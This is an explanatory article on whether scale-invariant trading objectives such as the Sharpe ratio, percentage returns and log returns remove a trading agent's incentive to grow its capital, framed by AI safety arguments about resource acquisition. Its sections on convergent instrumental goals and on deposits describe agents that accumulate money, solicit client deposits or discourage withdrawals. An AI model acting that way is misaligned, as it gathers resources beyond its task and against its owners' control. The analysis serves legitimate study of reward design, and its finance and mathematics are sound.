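# Scale-invariant return objectives, the Sharpe ratio and the incentive to grow capital

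## What does it mean for a return objective to ignore portfolio size?

A trading agent is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell in financial markets. Its designer has to choose how to measure its success. Investors usually judge one another by percentage returns, or by measures that also account for risk, rather than by profit in money, because a manager with a billion dollars can earn more than a manager with a million while being much worse at the job. The best known of the measures that account for risk is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William F. Sharpe proposed in 1966 for comparing mutual funds. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, calls it the most widely used statistic for comparing trading strategies.

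Neither a percentage return nor a Sharpe ratio depends on how much money the agent manages. This is convenient for human fund managers, but it might matter more for artificial agents. Writers on AI safety worry that capable agents will accumulate money and other resources whatever their goals, and an objective that gives no credit for a bigger portfolio looks like an easy way to remove one reason to do so.

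### What a trading agent maximizes

Many trading agents learn by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes things like recent prices and its current holdings, takes an action such as buying or selling, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, perhaps six months of simulated trading. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over an episode tends to increase.

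The total is usually discounted, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Researchers in the field often call this total the "return", but "total reward" avoids confusion with the financial term.

The designer sets the objective through the reward. If the reward at each step is the change in the account's dollar value, the undiscounted rewards over an episode add up to the money profit. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the ratio of the account's new value to its old value, they add up to log growth, the logarithm of the ratio of final wealth to starting wealth. The Sharpe ratio is harder to split into per-step rewards because it describes a whole series of returns. Designers can instead use the differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much the latest return changed a running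 Sharpe ratio.

### Why leave money out of the reward?

The worry about accumulation rests on the idea of a convergent instrumental goal. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else. It is convergent if it helps "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Tarsney (2025) quotes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The standard example is staying in operation, since an agent that has been switched off achieves very little. Another is acquiring resources, the central case in *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital's encyclopedia on AI alignment. It cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that all computing and physical action use up things like matter and energy, so an agent with more of them can do better at nearly any goal. Money counts as a resource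 here because it buys most of the others, including computing power and other people's labor.

The argument applies even if the agent does not like money. Arbital compares the case to air travel. Nearly everyone on an airplane has bought a ticket, and their wish to get somewhere explains this without assuming a drive to buy tickets. The argument does not cover every possible agent. An agent with a limited task and a penalty for side effects might gather only what the task needed, though someone would have to build it that way on purpose.

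Philosophers disagree about whether power is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney, who treats resources as one form of power, concludes that the claim contains at least an element of truth but may not help much in predicting what a particular agent will do. Of the two sceptics he reports, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but denies that power is one of them, while Thorstad argues that the existing theorems on power-seeking do not establish what their proponents claim.

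An agent rewarded for profit has money as its final goal, so given any plan, it prefers another that ends with one more dollar. If its score instead ignores the size of the portfolio, two plans with the same series of returns score the same, even if one ends with more dollars. The agent then has no direct reason to prefer the plan that ends with more, which is why such a score appeals to designers. It might still find money useful as a means of getting a better score, and the definition of the score does not determine whether it would.

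### The measures, computed on six months of trading

The return over a period is the gain or loss divided by the starting capital. The excess return is the return minus the return on a riskless asset over the same period. *Morningstar's Performance Measures* (Sharpe, 1997) uses 90-day US Treasury bills as the riskless asset. In an invented example, a fund starts with $1 million, and Treasury bills pay 0.4% a month for the next six months.

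| Month | Capital at start | Capital at end | Return | Excess return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,024,000 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 2 | $1,024,000 | $1,007,616 | −1.6% | −2.0% |
| 3 | $1,007,616 | $1,051,951 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 | $1,051,951 | $1,066,678 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 5 | $1,066,678 | $1,060,278 | −0.6% | −1.0% |
| 6 | $1,060,278 | $1,085,725 | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The money profit is $85,725. Log growth is the logarithm of 1.0857, or about 0.082. The average monthly return is 1.4% and the average excess return is 1.0%.

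The standard deviation measures how widely the excess returns scatter around their average. To get it, subtract the average from each month's figure, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. Here the differences are 1, −3, 3, 0, −2 and 1 percentage points. Their squares add up to 24, the average square is 4, and the standard deviation is 2.0%. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by this standard deviation:

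Sharpe ratio = 1.0% / 2.0% = 0.5 per month.

The fund-rating company Morningstar uses the sample standard deviation in *Standard Deviation and Sharpe Ratio*, which here means dividing the sum of squares by five instead of six. That gives a standard deviation of 2.19% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.46. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the series gets longer.

The effect of luck does not fade so quickly. Pav distinguishes the observed ratio from the underlying one, which uses the true mean and standard deviation of the process that generates the returns. When the underlying ratio is small, the observed ratio varies around it with a standard deviation of roughly one divided by the square root of the number of periods. For six monthly returns that is about 0.41, so a measured ratio of 0.5 is weak evidence that the fund has any skill.

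### Size and leverage

If the same strategy had a billion dollars and earned the same returns, every sum in the table would be a thousand times larger. A return is the gain divided by the starting capital, so the factor of a thousand cancels. Size invariance means that a score doesn't change when every sum of money is multiplied by the same number. Any score computed from returns alone has this property, whether or not it takes risk into account.

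A size-invariant formula gives a small fund and a large one the same score if they earn the same returns, but a real fund's returns may well depend on its size. *Morningstar's Performance Measures* sorted 1,286 mutual funds by total assets over the years 1994 to 1996 and found that the larger funds tended to have higher Sharpe ratios. Most of that difference seems to have come from their lower costs. With expenses and turnover held constant, the remaining effect of size was small and not statistically significant.

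Leverage invariance is a different property. Leverage is the value of the positions an agent holds divided by its own capital. Suppose the fund with $1 million borrows another million at the Treasury bill rate and puts all of it into the same strategy, giving it a leverage of 2. In the first month the positions gain 2.4% of $2 million, or $48,000. The fund pays $4,000 in interest and keeps $44,000, a 4.4% return on its own capital. Its excess return is 4.0%, compared with 2.0% without leverage. If the fund resets its borrowing each month to keep leverage at 2, every month's excess return doubles. The average excess return rises from 1.0% to 2.0% and the standard deviation from 2.0% to 4.0%, so the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.5.

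The general proof takes three lines in Sharpe, in *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement*, a set of lecture slides from 1997. He considers a strategy that is long one asset and short another, so that it needs no capital of its own and an investor can run it at any scale. Write M for its mean return and SD for its standard deviation. At scale k,

M(k) = k × M(1)

SD(k) = k × SD(1)

M(k) / SD(k) = M(1) / SD(1).

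Buying a fund with money borrowed at the Treasury bill rate is a strategy of this kind, and its return is the fund's excess return. So multiplying every excess return by the same positive number k doesn't change the score.

Sharpe calls this result "scale-independent", and much of the confusion between the two properties comes from that word. He uses "scale" to mean the size of a position relative to the investor's capital, not the size of the capital itself. AllAboutAlpha (2014), an investment blog, likewise reports that the researcher Marcos López de Prado praised the Sharpe ratio as "scale invariant", explaining that leverage does not change it. A reader thinking of portfolio size could easily take such remarks to be about a fund growing from a million to a billion. The Sharpe ratio is also unaffected by portfolio size, but for the simpler reason that it is calculated from returns.

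The invented fund shows how four common objectives behave.

| Objective | $1 million, no borrowing | $1 billion, no borrowing | $1 million, leverage of 2 | Size-invariant | Leverage-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money profit | $85,725 | $85.7 million | $147,631 | No | No |
| Log growth | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.138 | Yes | No |
| Average monthly return | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% | Yes | No |
| Monthly Sharpe ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

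Leverage invariance and size invariance are separate properties, although no row in the table has the first without the second. An agent scored on its Sharpe ratio multiplied by the dollars it manages would gain nothing from constant borrowing but a great deal from attracting deposits.

Leverage invariance is also the more fragile of the two, because it holds only under three conditions. First, leverage must be constant, as AllAboutAlpha notes. If the example fund had doubled its positions for only the first three months, its ratio would have been 0.44, and if it had doubled them for only the last three, the ratio would have been 0.53. Second, the fund must borrow at the riskless rate. If the lender charged 0.5% a month instead of 0.4%, the levered fund's ratio would fall to 0.475. Third, the formula must use excess returns. Some writers, including Pav, define the ratio on plain returns,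 which makes no difference when the riskless rate is zero. But when the riskless rate is 0.4% a month, the plain ratio is 0.7 for the unlevered fund and 0.6 for the levered one.

An investor might want a score that leaves out how much risk a fund takes because she can adjust the risk afterwards. *Morningstar's Performance Measures* gives the example of an investor who wants a standard deviation of 10% and must choose between two funds. Fund Y has exactly that risk and an expected return of 11%. Fund X is riskier, but putting two thirds of her money in X and one third in Treasury bills also gives a standard deviation of 10%, with an expected return of 12%. X is the better choice for her, and anyone could tell this from its higher Sharpe ratio without knowing how much risk she wants. The ratio suits an investor who will hold a single risky fund and can borrow or lend as much as she likes.

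The alternative is to build a risk preference into the score. *Morningstar's Performance Measures* calls such measures utility-based. They subtract some multiple of risk from return, whereas the Sharpe ratio divides return by risk. If the score is the average excess return minus a quarter of the standard deviation, the example fund scores 0.5 percentage points unlevered and 1.0 with a leverage of 2. Such a score is size-invariant, but it depends directly on the leverage the agent chooses.

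### The ratio depends on the calendar

A Sharpe ratio means little unless we know the period each return covers. Over twelve months, the average excess return is about twelve times the monthly one. Good and bad months partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows only by a factor of the square root of twelve, about 3.46. The ratio therefore also grows by a factor of 3.46, from 0.5 per month to 1.73 per year for the example fund. In practice, Pav expects underlying ratios not much above 0.16 on daily returns, which is about 2.5 a year over 252 trading days.

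The conversion is only approximate. *Morningstar's Performance Measures* states that it assumes compounding is negligible and returns have no serial correlation, meaning that one month's return carries no information about the next. In *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, Lo (2002) found that serial correlation in monthly returns could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for it could change the ranking of funds dramatically.

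## Does rewarding percentage return remove the reason to grow wealth?

A percentage return is the simplest score that ignores portfolio size. But an agent earns many returns over an episode, and its designer has to combine them into one total. Adding up the logarithms of the returns rewards the agent for growing its wealth as much as possible. A sum of plain percentages tracks wealth less closely, so the agent may pursue high returns while its account shrinks. Using percentages makes no difference for agents that have no reason to accumulate wealth because the simulation keeps taking their winnings away.

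### Log returns add up to growth

Write W0 for the agent's wealth at the start, W1 for its wealth after one period, and so on up to WT. If r1 is the percentage return in the first period, which economists also call the simple return, then 1 + r1 = W1 / W0. The log return is the logarithm of that ratio. Wealth compounds by multiplication:

WT / W0 = (W1 / W0) × (W2 / W1) × … × (WT / WT−1)

Every sum between the first and the last appears once above a line and once below, and cancels. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

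log(1 + r1) + log(1 + r2) + … + log(1 + rT) = log(WT / W0) = log WT − log W0.

The invented $1 million fund has six monthly log returns of 0.024, −0.016, 0.043, 0.014, −0.006 and 0.024. They add up to about 0.082, the log growth over the half year.

No action can change the starting wealth, so log W0 is a constant. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of its log returns therefore maximizes the expected logarithm of its final wealth. It ignores its starting wealth but still prefers more final wealth to less.

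Discounting changes little here. With a discount factor below one, the total becomes a positively weighted sum of log wealth at every later date. The agent is still rewarded for being richer at each date, and for getting richer sooner.

This reward is common. According to *Cost-Sensitive Portfolio Selection via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most existing methods use it when they leave out transaction costs. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, use it because compound return is not additive and their agent needs a reward at every step. Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, state that the agent's job is to maximize the final value of the portfolio, and they reward the average log return for that purpose. In three simulations of cryptocurrency trading, of about 50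 days each, their agents multiplied the starting capital by factors of 4 to 47. The simulations assumed that the agents' own orders did not move prices, so these figures are probably too high, but nothing about the agents suggests that the reward discouraged growth.

A logarithmic reward makes an agent careful about risk, but it still rewards growth at every level of wealth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2019) rejected log rewards on the grounds that the logarithm penalizes large increases in wealth. A 100% gain does add only 0.69 to the score, and a 50% loss takes all of it away. But going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds the same 0.69 as going from $1 million to $2 million.

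### Kelly's gambler

The classic argument for maximizing log growth comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do, and can still bet at even odds. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p.

Betting everything on every tip gives the highest expected capital, (2q)^N times the starting sum after N bets. It also ruins the gambler at the first wrong tip. Suppose instead that he bets a fixed fraction f of his capital each time. After W wins and L losses he has

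V = (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L × V0,

and over a long series his log growth per bet approaches

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest when f = q − p. If 60% of the tips are right, the gambler should bet 20% of his capital each time, and it will grow by about 2% per bet. Kelly showed that if the game never ends, this gambler will, with probability one, get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction and stay ahead.

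Kelly wrote that his criterion had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because it is additive over repeated bets, which lets the law of large numbers apply. So a designer who rewards log returns is using a well-known method for ending up with more money than other bettors.

The economist Paul Samuelson disputed the advice to maximize expected log growth for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted in 2011), he argued that following it at each stage need not serve an investor with a different utility function, even approximately, however long the sequence. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, accepts the point and illustrates the risk with a simulated investor who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, Kelly betting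 left a median of $17,269 and multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but in the worst run it left $18. The dispute is about whether an investor ought to want maximum log growth, and neither side doubts that an agent scored on log growth would want it.

### Simple returns

Suppose an asset gains 100% in one period and loses 60% in the next. The average return is +20%, but $1 grows to $2 and then falls to $0.80. The table compares holding all of one's capital in the asset with holding a third in the asset and the rest in cash that pays nothing, rebalanced after the first period.

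| Share in the asset | Sum of simple returns | Sum of log returns | What becomes of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +40% | −0.22 | $0.80 |
| One third | +13% | +0.06 | $1.07 |
| None | 0% | 0 | $1.00 |

The simple returns rank the losing strategy first. The log returns rank the strategies by final wealth, as they must.

Now suppose an asset is equally likely to gain 100% or lose 60% in each period. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an agent rewarded with simple returns picks the highest average return in each period, regardless of the spread, which economists call risk neutrality. The agent therefore puts everything into the asset every time. After 20 periods, the average outcome is $38 for each dollar invested, but the median is 11 cents, and only about a quarter of runs end above a dollar.

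An agent that maximized expected dollars would make the same bets here. The two agents choose differently when they can foresee the path of returns. Offered a certain +100% followed by a certain −60%, or a certain +10% twice, the agent that adds simple returns takes the first path because it scores 40 points instead of 20. Each dollar it starts with becomes $0.80, when it could have become $1.21. Adding simple returns therefore weakens the reason to grow wealth by making the agent indifferent to compounding. The agent also has an incentive to borrow if it can, since leverage raises the average return even where it lowers growth.

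Rewarding money directly can have a similar result. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, discuss a coin toss that wins 50% of the stake or loses 40%. If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but after two rounds only one of the four equally likely paths is above the starting point. Over a long game, nearly every path falls towards zero. They also report that when researchers trained an agent on this game with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, it learned a less reckless strategy than staking everything but still ended with less than it started with.

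For the same coin, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) calculates that the best policy under a log reward is to bet a quarter of wealth each round, which gives long-run growth of about 0.6% a round. If a designer hoping to make the agent less acquisitive replaced dollar profit with log return in this game, the agent would reliably become richer.

### When the capital starts again

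Suppose a simulation gives the agent $1,000 at the start of every step and takes back whatever is there at the end. Its profit in dollars is then always 1,000 times its simple return. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change which policy is best, so rewarding dollars is equivalent to rewarding percentages. Under either reward, money earned in one step is of no use to the agent later. The reset therefore removes the reason to accumulate wealth, although someone who looked only at the reward might attribute this to the use of percentages.

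Kelly ended his paper with a case of this kind, in which a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should then put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payoff instead of maximizing log growth.

Many trading agents do not use past winnings to make larger trades. Moody and Saffell's *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* distinguishes additive profits, which suit a trader who buys a fixed number of shares or contracts each time, from multiplicative profits, which suit one who reinvests a fixed fraction of accumulated wealth. Zhang and colleagues chose additive profits for their agents, which traded 50 futures contracts. Their reward is a sum of money, so it is not size-invariant, but past winnings never enlarge the next trade.

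Resetting the capital at the end of each episode does much less to remove the incentive to grow it, because money earned in the first month of a six-month episode can still earn more in the second. The reset may also exist only in training. Jiang and colleagues trained their agents on short stretches of price history and divided the reward by the length of the stretch to make short and long runs comparable. Log returns add up across stretches as they do within one, so a policy that learns to grow capital quickly in each stretch will also grow a live account that is never reset, if the learning carries over.

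### Portfolio weights that ignore wealth

An agent may behave in the same way at every size and still want to be bigger. The standard example is power utility, which Toda (2017), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Programming*, uses to set out Samuelson's investment problem of 1969. Applied to final wealth W, it is

U(W) = W^(1−A) / (1−A),

where A is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. Log utility takes the place of this formula when A = 1. Final wealth is starting wealth W0 times a growth factor g, which depends on the portfolio, so

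U = W0^(1−A) × g^(1−A) / (1−A).

The term with W0 is positive and the same for every portfolio, so it cannot affect which portfolio is best, provided that large and small investors can earn the same returns.

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, worked out the best portfolio for an investor who trades continuously between a safe asset and a risky one. The share to hold in the risky asset is its expected excess return divided by the product of A and the variance of its returns. With an expected excess return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, an investor with A = 3 should hold half her wealth in the risky asset. This share is the same whether she has a thousand dollars or a billion, and it does not change as she gets older.

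She would still take the billion, because her utility rises with wealth at every level. An observer who saw only her constant portfolio weights could not tell that she prefers more wealth. Merton also solved the case of an investor with constant absolute risk aversion. This investor prefers more wealth too, but she keeps a fixed number of dollars in the risky asset, so the share of her wealth held there shrinks as she gets richer.

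The distinction matters when a designer decides what the agent can observe. Jiang and colleagues left portfolio value out of their agents' inputs because they considered it negligible next to the market's trading volume. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the logarithm of wealth among its agent's inputs. An agent cannot react to its account balance if the balance is not an input, but training on log returns will still favor policies that make the balance grow.

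### Deposits and withdrawals

So far, wealth has changed only through trading, as in Moody and Saffell's formulas. Real accounts also have deposits and withdrawals, so "the return" can mean different things.

Suppose an account starts with $100 and gains 50% in its first year, reaching $150. The client then deposits $850, and in the second year the account loses 20% and ends at $800. A time-weighted return compounds the returns from each period between deposits. Here that gives 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, a gain of 20% over two years, or about 9.5% a year. A money-weighted return is the single annual rate at which the client's deposits would have grown into the final balance. Here it is about −14.5% a year, because most of the money arrived just before the loss.

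The money-weighted and time-weighted returns are both size-invariant, but the deposit changes the money-weighted return, which would have been 9.5% a year if the agent had refused it. An agent rewarded for money-weighted return therefore has a reason to want money before good years and to refuse it before bad ones. The time-weighted return is 9.5% with or without the deposit, at least while the fund's size does not affect the returns available to it. If a larger fund earns less on each dollar, even an average of time-weighted returns can favor staying small.

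If the reward were the logarithm of the new account balance divided by the old one, the client's deposit would count as a 567% return and earn more than four times the reward of the first year's 50% gain. An agent that could influence clients would learn to solicit deposits and discourage withdrawals. Time-weighted log returns remove that incentive. The agent still tries to grow whatever money it has, but the owner can withdraw the profits every evening without lowering the agent's score.

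## Does maximizing the Sharpe ratio remove it?

Unlike an agent rewarded with log returns, which prefers more money to less at every level of wealth, an agent that maximizes its Sharpe ratio over a single period is indifferent between earning a little and earning a lot if risk grows in proportion. It will sometimes give up a gain to raise its ratio. Over several periods, it acts as if it had a target for its wealth, but the Sharpe ratio does not limit how high that target can be.

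### One period

Constant borrowing at the riskless rate doesn't change the Sharpe ratio, so an agent that trades for a single period can choose any scale without affecting its score. Suppose it manages $1 million and has a strategy with a ratio of 0.5. On a small scale, its expected excess return over Treasury bills is 1%, or $10,000. With twenty times the leverage, the expected excess return is $200,000, and the score is still 0.5.

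The same holds for the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, point out that an investor who can reach the highest possible ratio can do so at any positive expected excess return. Maximizing the ratio therefore determines which risks to take and in what proportions, but not how much total risk to take.

A human investor can choose how much risk to take, but an agent scored only on the Sharpe ratio has nobody to make that choice for it. A position limit might determine how much risk the agent takes, or the settings it happened to start training with might.

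So the objective gives the agent no reason to want either more money or less. An indifferent agent would accept the larger position if the broker waived a small fee, whereas an agent that wanted to stay small would turn it down despite a minor advantage like that.

### Gains that lower the score

Standard deviation counts distance from the average in both directions, so an unusually large gain adds to measured risk just as a loss does. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) compares two bets, each with three equally likely outcomes. Bet A pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2. Bet B pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. B never pays less than A and sometimes pays twice as much, but its Sharpe ratio is only 0.802, compared with 0.811 for A. If the owner of B gives away 0.9 in the best outcome, keeping 1.5, the ratio rises to 0.816.

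In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) takes an investment with an average return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an extra 25% return. This lowers the Sharpe ratio from 0.1 to 0.0995. His formula implies that an extra return below about 20% would have raised the ratio, however small its chance.

Normally distributed returns have the same problem. Zhitlukhin (2018), in *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance*, gives the example of a normally distributed return with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the investor discards any return above 1, the Sharpe ratio rises from 1 to about 1.03, even though the expected return falls by 40%.

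Goetzmann and colleagues imagine analysts who know which companies in their own industry will do best over the coming year. Every year from 1981 to 1999, each analyst buys the better half of the industry and shorts the worse half, selling borrowed shares to profit if they fall. A fund that divides its capital equally among the analysts earns 64% a year on average, 46% in its worst year and 101% in its best. Yet its Sharpe ratio is only 4.26, while researchers who test ordinary stock-picking strategies on past data often report ratios between 1 and 3.

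The fund's good years hold its Sharpe ratio down. If it had thrown away enough money in its two best years, 1982 and 1999, to reduce each year's gain to the 79% of its third-best year, its ratio would have been about 5.5. If it had kept a gain of exactly 46% every year, the standard deviation would have been zero and the ratio infinite.

Zhitlukhin proposes a fix, the monotone Sharpe ratio, which is the highest Sharpe ratio an investor could get by discarding part of the return. Using it would remove the agent's reason to destroy money, but gains beyond the point where discarding begins would still add nothing to the score.

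### The payoff with the highest ratio

Goetzmann and colleagues work out how far an agent would go if it could choose any pattern of gains and losses, in a market where investors can trade every contingent claim. A contingent claim pays $1 if one particular state of the world occurs, such as a recession, and nothing otherwise.

Each state has a true probability p and a risk-neutral probability q, which is today's price of the claim on that state multiplied by one plus the riskless interest rate. Someone who owns a claim on every state is certain to receive $1, so the values of q add up to one, as probabilities do. Investors will pay more for a dollar in a slump than for a dollar in a boom, so q is usually larger than p in a slump.

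Let x be the agent's excess return in a given state. The agent pays for its positions with money borrowed at the riskless rate, so they need no capital of its own, and the sum of qx over all states must be zero. Fix the mean excess return, the sum of px, at some positive number m. The highest Sharpe ratio then comes from the smallest variance, and with the mean fixed, that means the smallest sum of px². The standard method for minimizing under two constraints (Lagrange multipliers, here called a and c) gives

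px − ap + cq = 0, so x = a − c(q/p).

Putting this into the two constraints gives

a − c = m

a − c Σ(q²/p) = 0,

where Σ means the sum over all states. Subtracting the second line from the first gives c = m / (Σ(q²/p) − 1). The variance works out as cm, so the squared Sharpe ratio is m² / cm, or m / c. Writing S* for the highest possible ratio,

S*² = Σ(q²/p) − 1

x* = m + (m / S*²)(1 − q/p).

The agent takes its gains in states where money is cheap relative to their probability, and its losses where money is expensive. An invented market with three states shows the pattern:

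| State | p | q | q/p | x* if m = 1% | x* if m = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −5% | −10% |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Boom | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 5% | 10% |

Both payoffs have a Sharpe ratio of 0.29, the highest this market allows.

Since q/p cannot be negative, x* cannot exceed m(1 + 1/S*²), which caps the agent's gains. Its losses may be unbounded, because q/p has no upper limit in many models.

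Goetzmann and colleagues work out the case of a stock index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, when the interest rate is 5%. They assume that the index's log return follows a bell curve. With continuous compounding, the index has an expected excess return of about 11% over the year and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. The best payoff based on the index has a ratio of 0.748, and a manager can get close to it with a couple of ordinary options. If m is also 11%, the cap is about 31%. Their formula gives these results:

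| Change in the index | Excess return on the index | Excess return on the best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | −35% | −112% |
| −20% | −25% | −48% |
| −10% | −15% | −16% |
| 0% | −5% | 2% |
| +20% | 15% | 18% |
| +50% | 45% | 26% |
| +100% | 95% | 29% |

An agent with this payoff does a little better than the index in ordinary years but far worse in a crash. It also gives up nearly all the benefit of a great boom, because it has a target and places no value on money beyond it. Starting with $1 million, it could never end the year more than about $308,000 ahead of Treasury bills.

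A designer worried about accumulation can rely on this cap to limit the agent's gains only once someone has fixed the scale, because the cap is a multiple of m and the objective leaves m free. If the agent doubles its leverage, m rises to 22% and the cap to 62%, but the ratio is still 0.748.

The possibility of bankruptcy gives the agent a slight reason to keep its positions small. In the table, a 30% fall in the index leaves it owing money. If the agent cannot lose more than it has, it cannot quite reach a ratio of 0.748, but it can get as close as it likes by choosing a small enough m, since smaller positions rarely hit that limit. The advantage is tiny here because at m = 11% the agent runs out of money only if the index falls by about 29%, which happens about once in 1,600 years in this model.

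### Betting less after gains and more after losses

An agent that trades repeatedly can adjust its positions as it goes. Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang (2007), in *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings*, give a four-quarter example. In each quarter a stock gains 10% with probability 60% or loses 10% with probability 40%, and cash pays nothing. The agent maximizes the Sharpe ratio of its return over the whole year. The example uses a target expected return of 2% a quarter, but the highest ratio is the same for any positive target.

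That ratio is 0.4212. The expected return for the year is 8.24%, so the formula for the cap gives 8.24% × (1 + 1/0.4212²), or about 54.7%. An agent that starts with $1 million therefore has a ceiling of $1.547 million. The best strategy turns out to be simple. At the start of each quarter, the agent holds stock worth twice the gap between its wealth and the ceiling. (The factor of two is the stock's expected return, 0.02, divided by its average squared return, 0.01.)

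| Results so far | Wealth | Stock held | Stock as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,094,000 | 109% |
| One gain | $1,109,000 | $875,000 | 79% |
| Three gains | $1,267,000 | $560,000 | 44% |
| One loss | $891,000 | $1,313,000 | 147% |
| Three losses | $602,000 | $1,891,000 | 314% |

The odds are the same every quarter, so an investor with power utility would keep a constant share of wealth in the stock. The Sharpe maximizer instead invests less in the stock as it approaches its ceiling, and after three losses it borrows more than twice its own capital to catch up. It has no incentive to grow its capital past the ceiling, but below the ceiling the incentive is strong, especially just after a loss. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate how much a manager with an existing track record should borrow, and they also find that bad results call for more risk.

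When prices move continuously, the agent's wealth approaches the ceiling without crossing it, and only a sudden jump in the market can push it above. Černý and colleagues calculate the benefit of discarding the surplus over one year for a stock with occasional jumps. The agent has about a 2% chance of finishing above the ceiling, and discarding the surplus raises its Sharpe ratio only from 1.320 to 1.322, so it has very little to gain by discarding money in a market like this.

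Fund managers may behave in a similar way. Brown, Harlow and Starks reported in 1996 that mutual funds with poor results in the first half of the year tended to take more risk in the second. About 55% of the funds with below-median returns then raised their volatility by more than the median fund did, though later researchers disputed the finding. When Cvitanić and colleagues simulated 3,000 funds that maximized a one-year Sharpe ratio, the share was about 60% to 67%, depending on the target return. The usual explanation for the pattern is that managers gamble to catch up with their rivals because investors send new money to the winners. The simulation shows that managers with no interest in attracting deposits could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence that managers want bigger funds.

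### When the manager has a shorter horizon

If the manager in the four-quarter example maximizes the Sharpe ratio separately for each half of the year, the ratio for the whole year falls from 0.4212 to 0.4027. The best strategies for the two halves do not combine into the best strategy for the year.

The ceiling also resets at the start of each half-year, to about 52% above the manager's wealth at that time. A successful half-year raises the next ceiling, so no level of wealth is permanently enough.

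Cvitanić and colleagues consider the limit in which the manager looks only an instant ahead. The manager then keeps a constant share of wealth in the stock, exactly as an investor with power utility would. In their example, the riskless rate is 3%, and the stock has an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 20%, so its excess return divided by its volatility is 0.35. The investor's matching risk aversion, A, is 0.35² divided by the target return's excess over the riskless rate. For a target of 14% a year, A is about 1.1, which is close to log utility, so a manager who maximizes the Sharpe ratio from moment to moment can trade almost exactly like Kelly's gambler.

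They also measure how much a manager's short horizon lowers a patient investor's Sharpe ratio. The table compares the best possible ratio over each horizon with the ratio the investor gets from a manager who starts again every quarter.

| Investor's horizon | Best possible ratio | Quarterly manager, 6% target | Quarterly manager, 14% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.333 |
| 5 years | 0.919 | 0.729 | 0.548 |
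| 30 years | 6.201 | 1.211 | 0.244 |

For a given target, both strategies have the same expected return, so the quarterly manager's only disadvantage is extra risk. Over five years with a 6% target, the standard deviation of the quarterly manager's results is 26% higher than necessary. The gap is much wider when expected returns drift around a long-run average.

Results over longer horizons need some caution because the quarterly manager compounds wealth, which spreads out the good outcomes much more than the bad ones. In the limiting case with a 14% target, the median account grows about fifteenfold over 30 years, but the 30-year Sharpe ratio is only about 0.22. The quarterly manager also gets a lower 30-year ratio with the higher target. If a designer scored such an agent on its 30-year Sharpe ratio and let it choose its own target, the agent would have a reason to grow wealth more slowly.

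An agent that planned for all 30 years from the start would have no such reason. It could achieve the best possible ratio, 6.201, at any target, but the target would set a ceiling on its capital. The ceiling is about 6 times the starting capital with a 6% target and about 68 times with a 14% target. The agent would nearly always finish close to the ceiling for its chosen target, but only because the model allows unlimited borrowing after losses, even when the agent is already in debt.

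## How is the Sharpe ratio turned into a reward, and how do agents trained on it behave?

The agents in the last section already maximized the Sharpe ratio. To train such an agent by reinforcement learning, a designer has to supply a reward at every step, and a ratio does not divide naturally into steps. The usual solution is the differential Sharpe ratio. Like the ordinary ratio, it is unaffected by constant leverage, but beyond a certain point further gains lower the score. Agents trained on it have beaten some standard investment strategies in simulation, but they have not reliably beaten agents trained on plain returns. These experiments provide little evidence about accumulation, because their designers fixed how much the agents could hold.

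### Why a ratio makes an awkward reward

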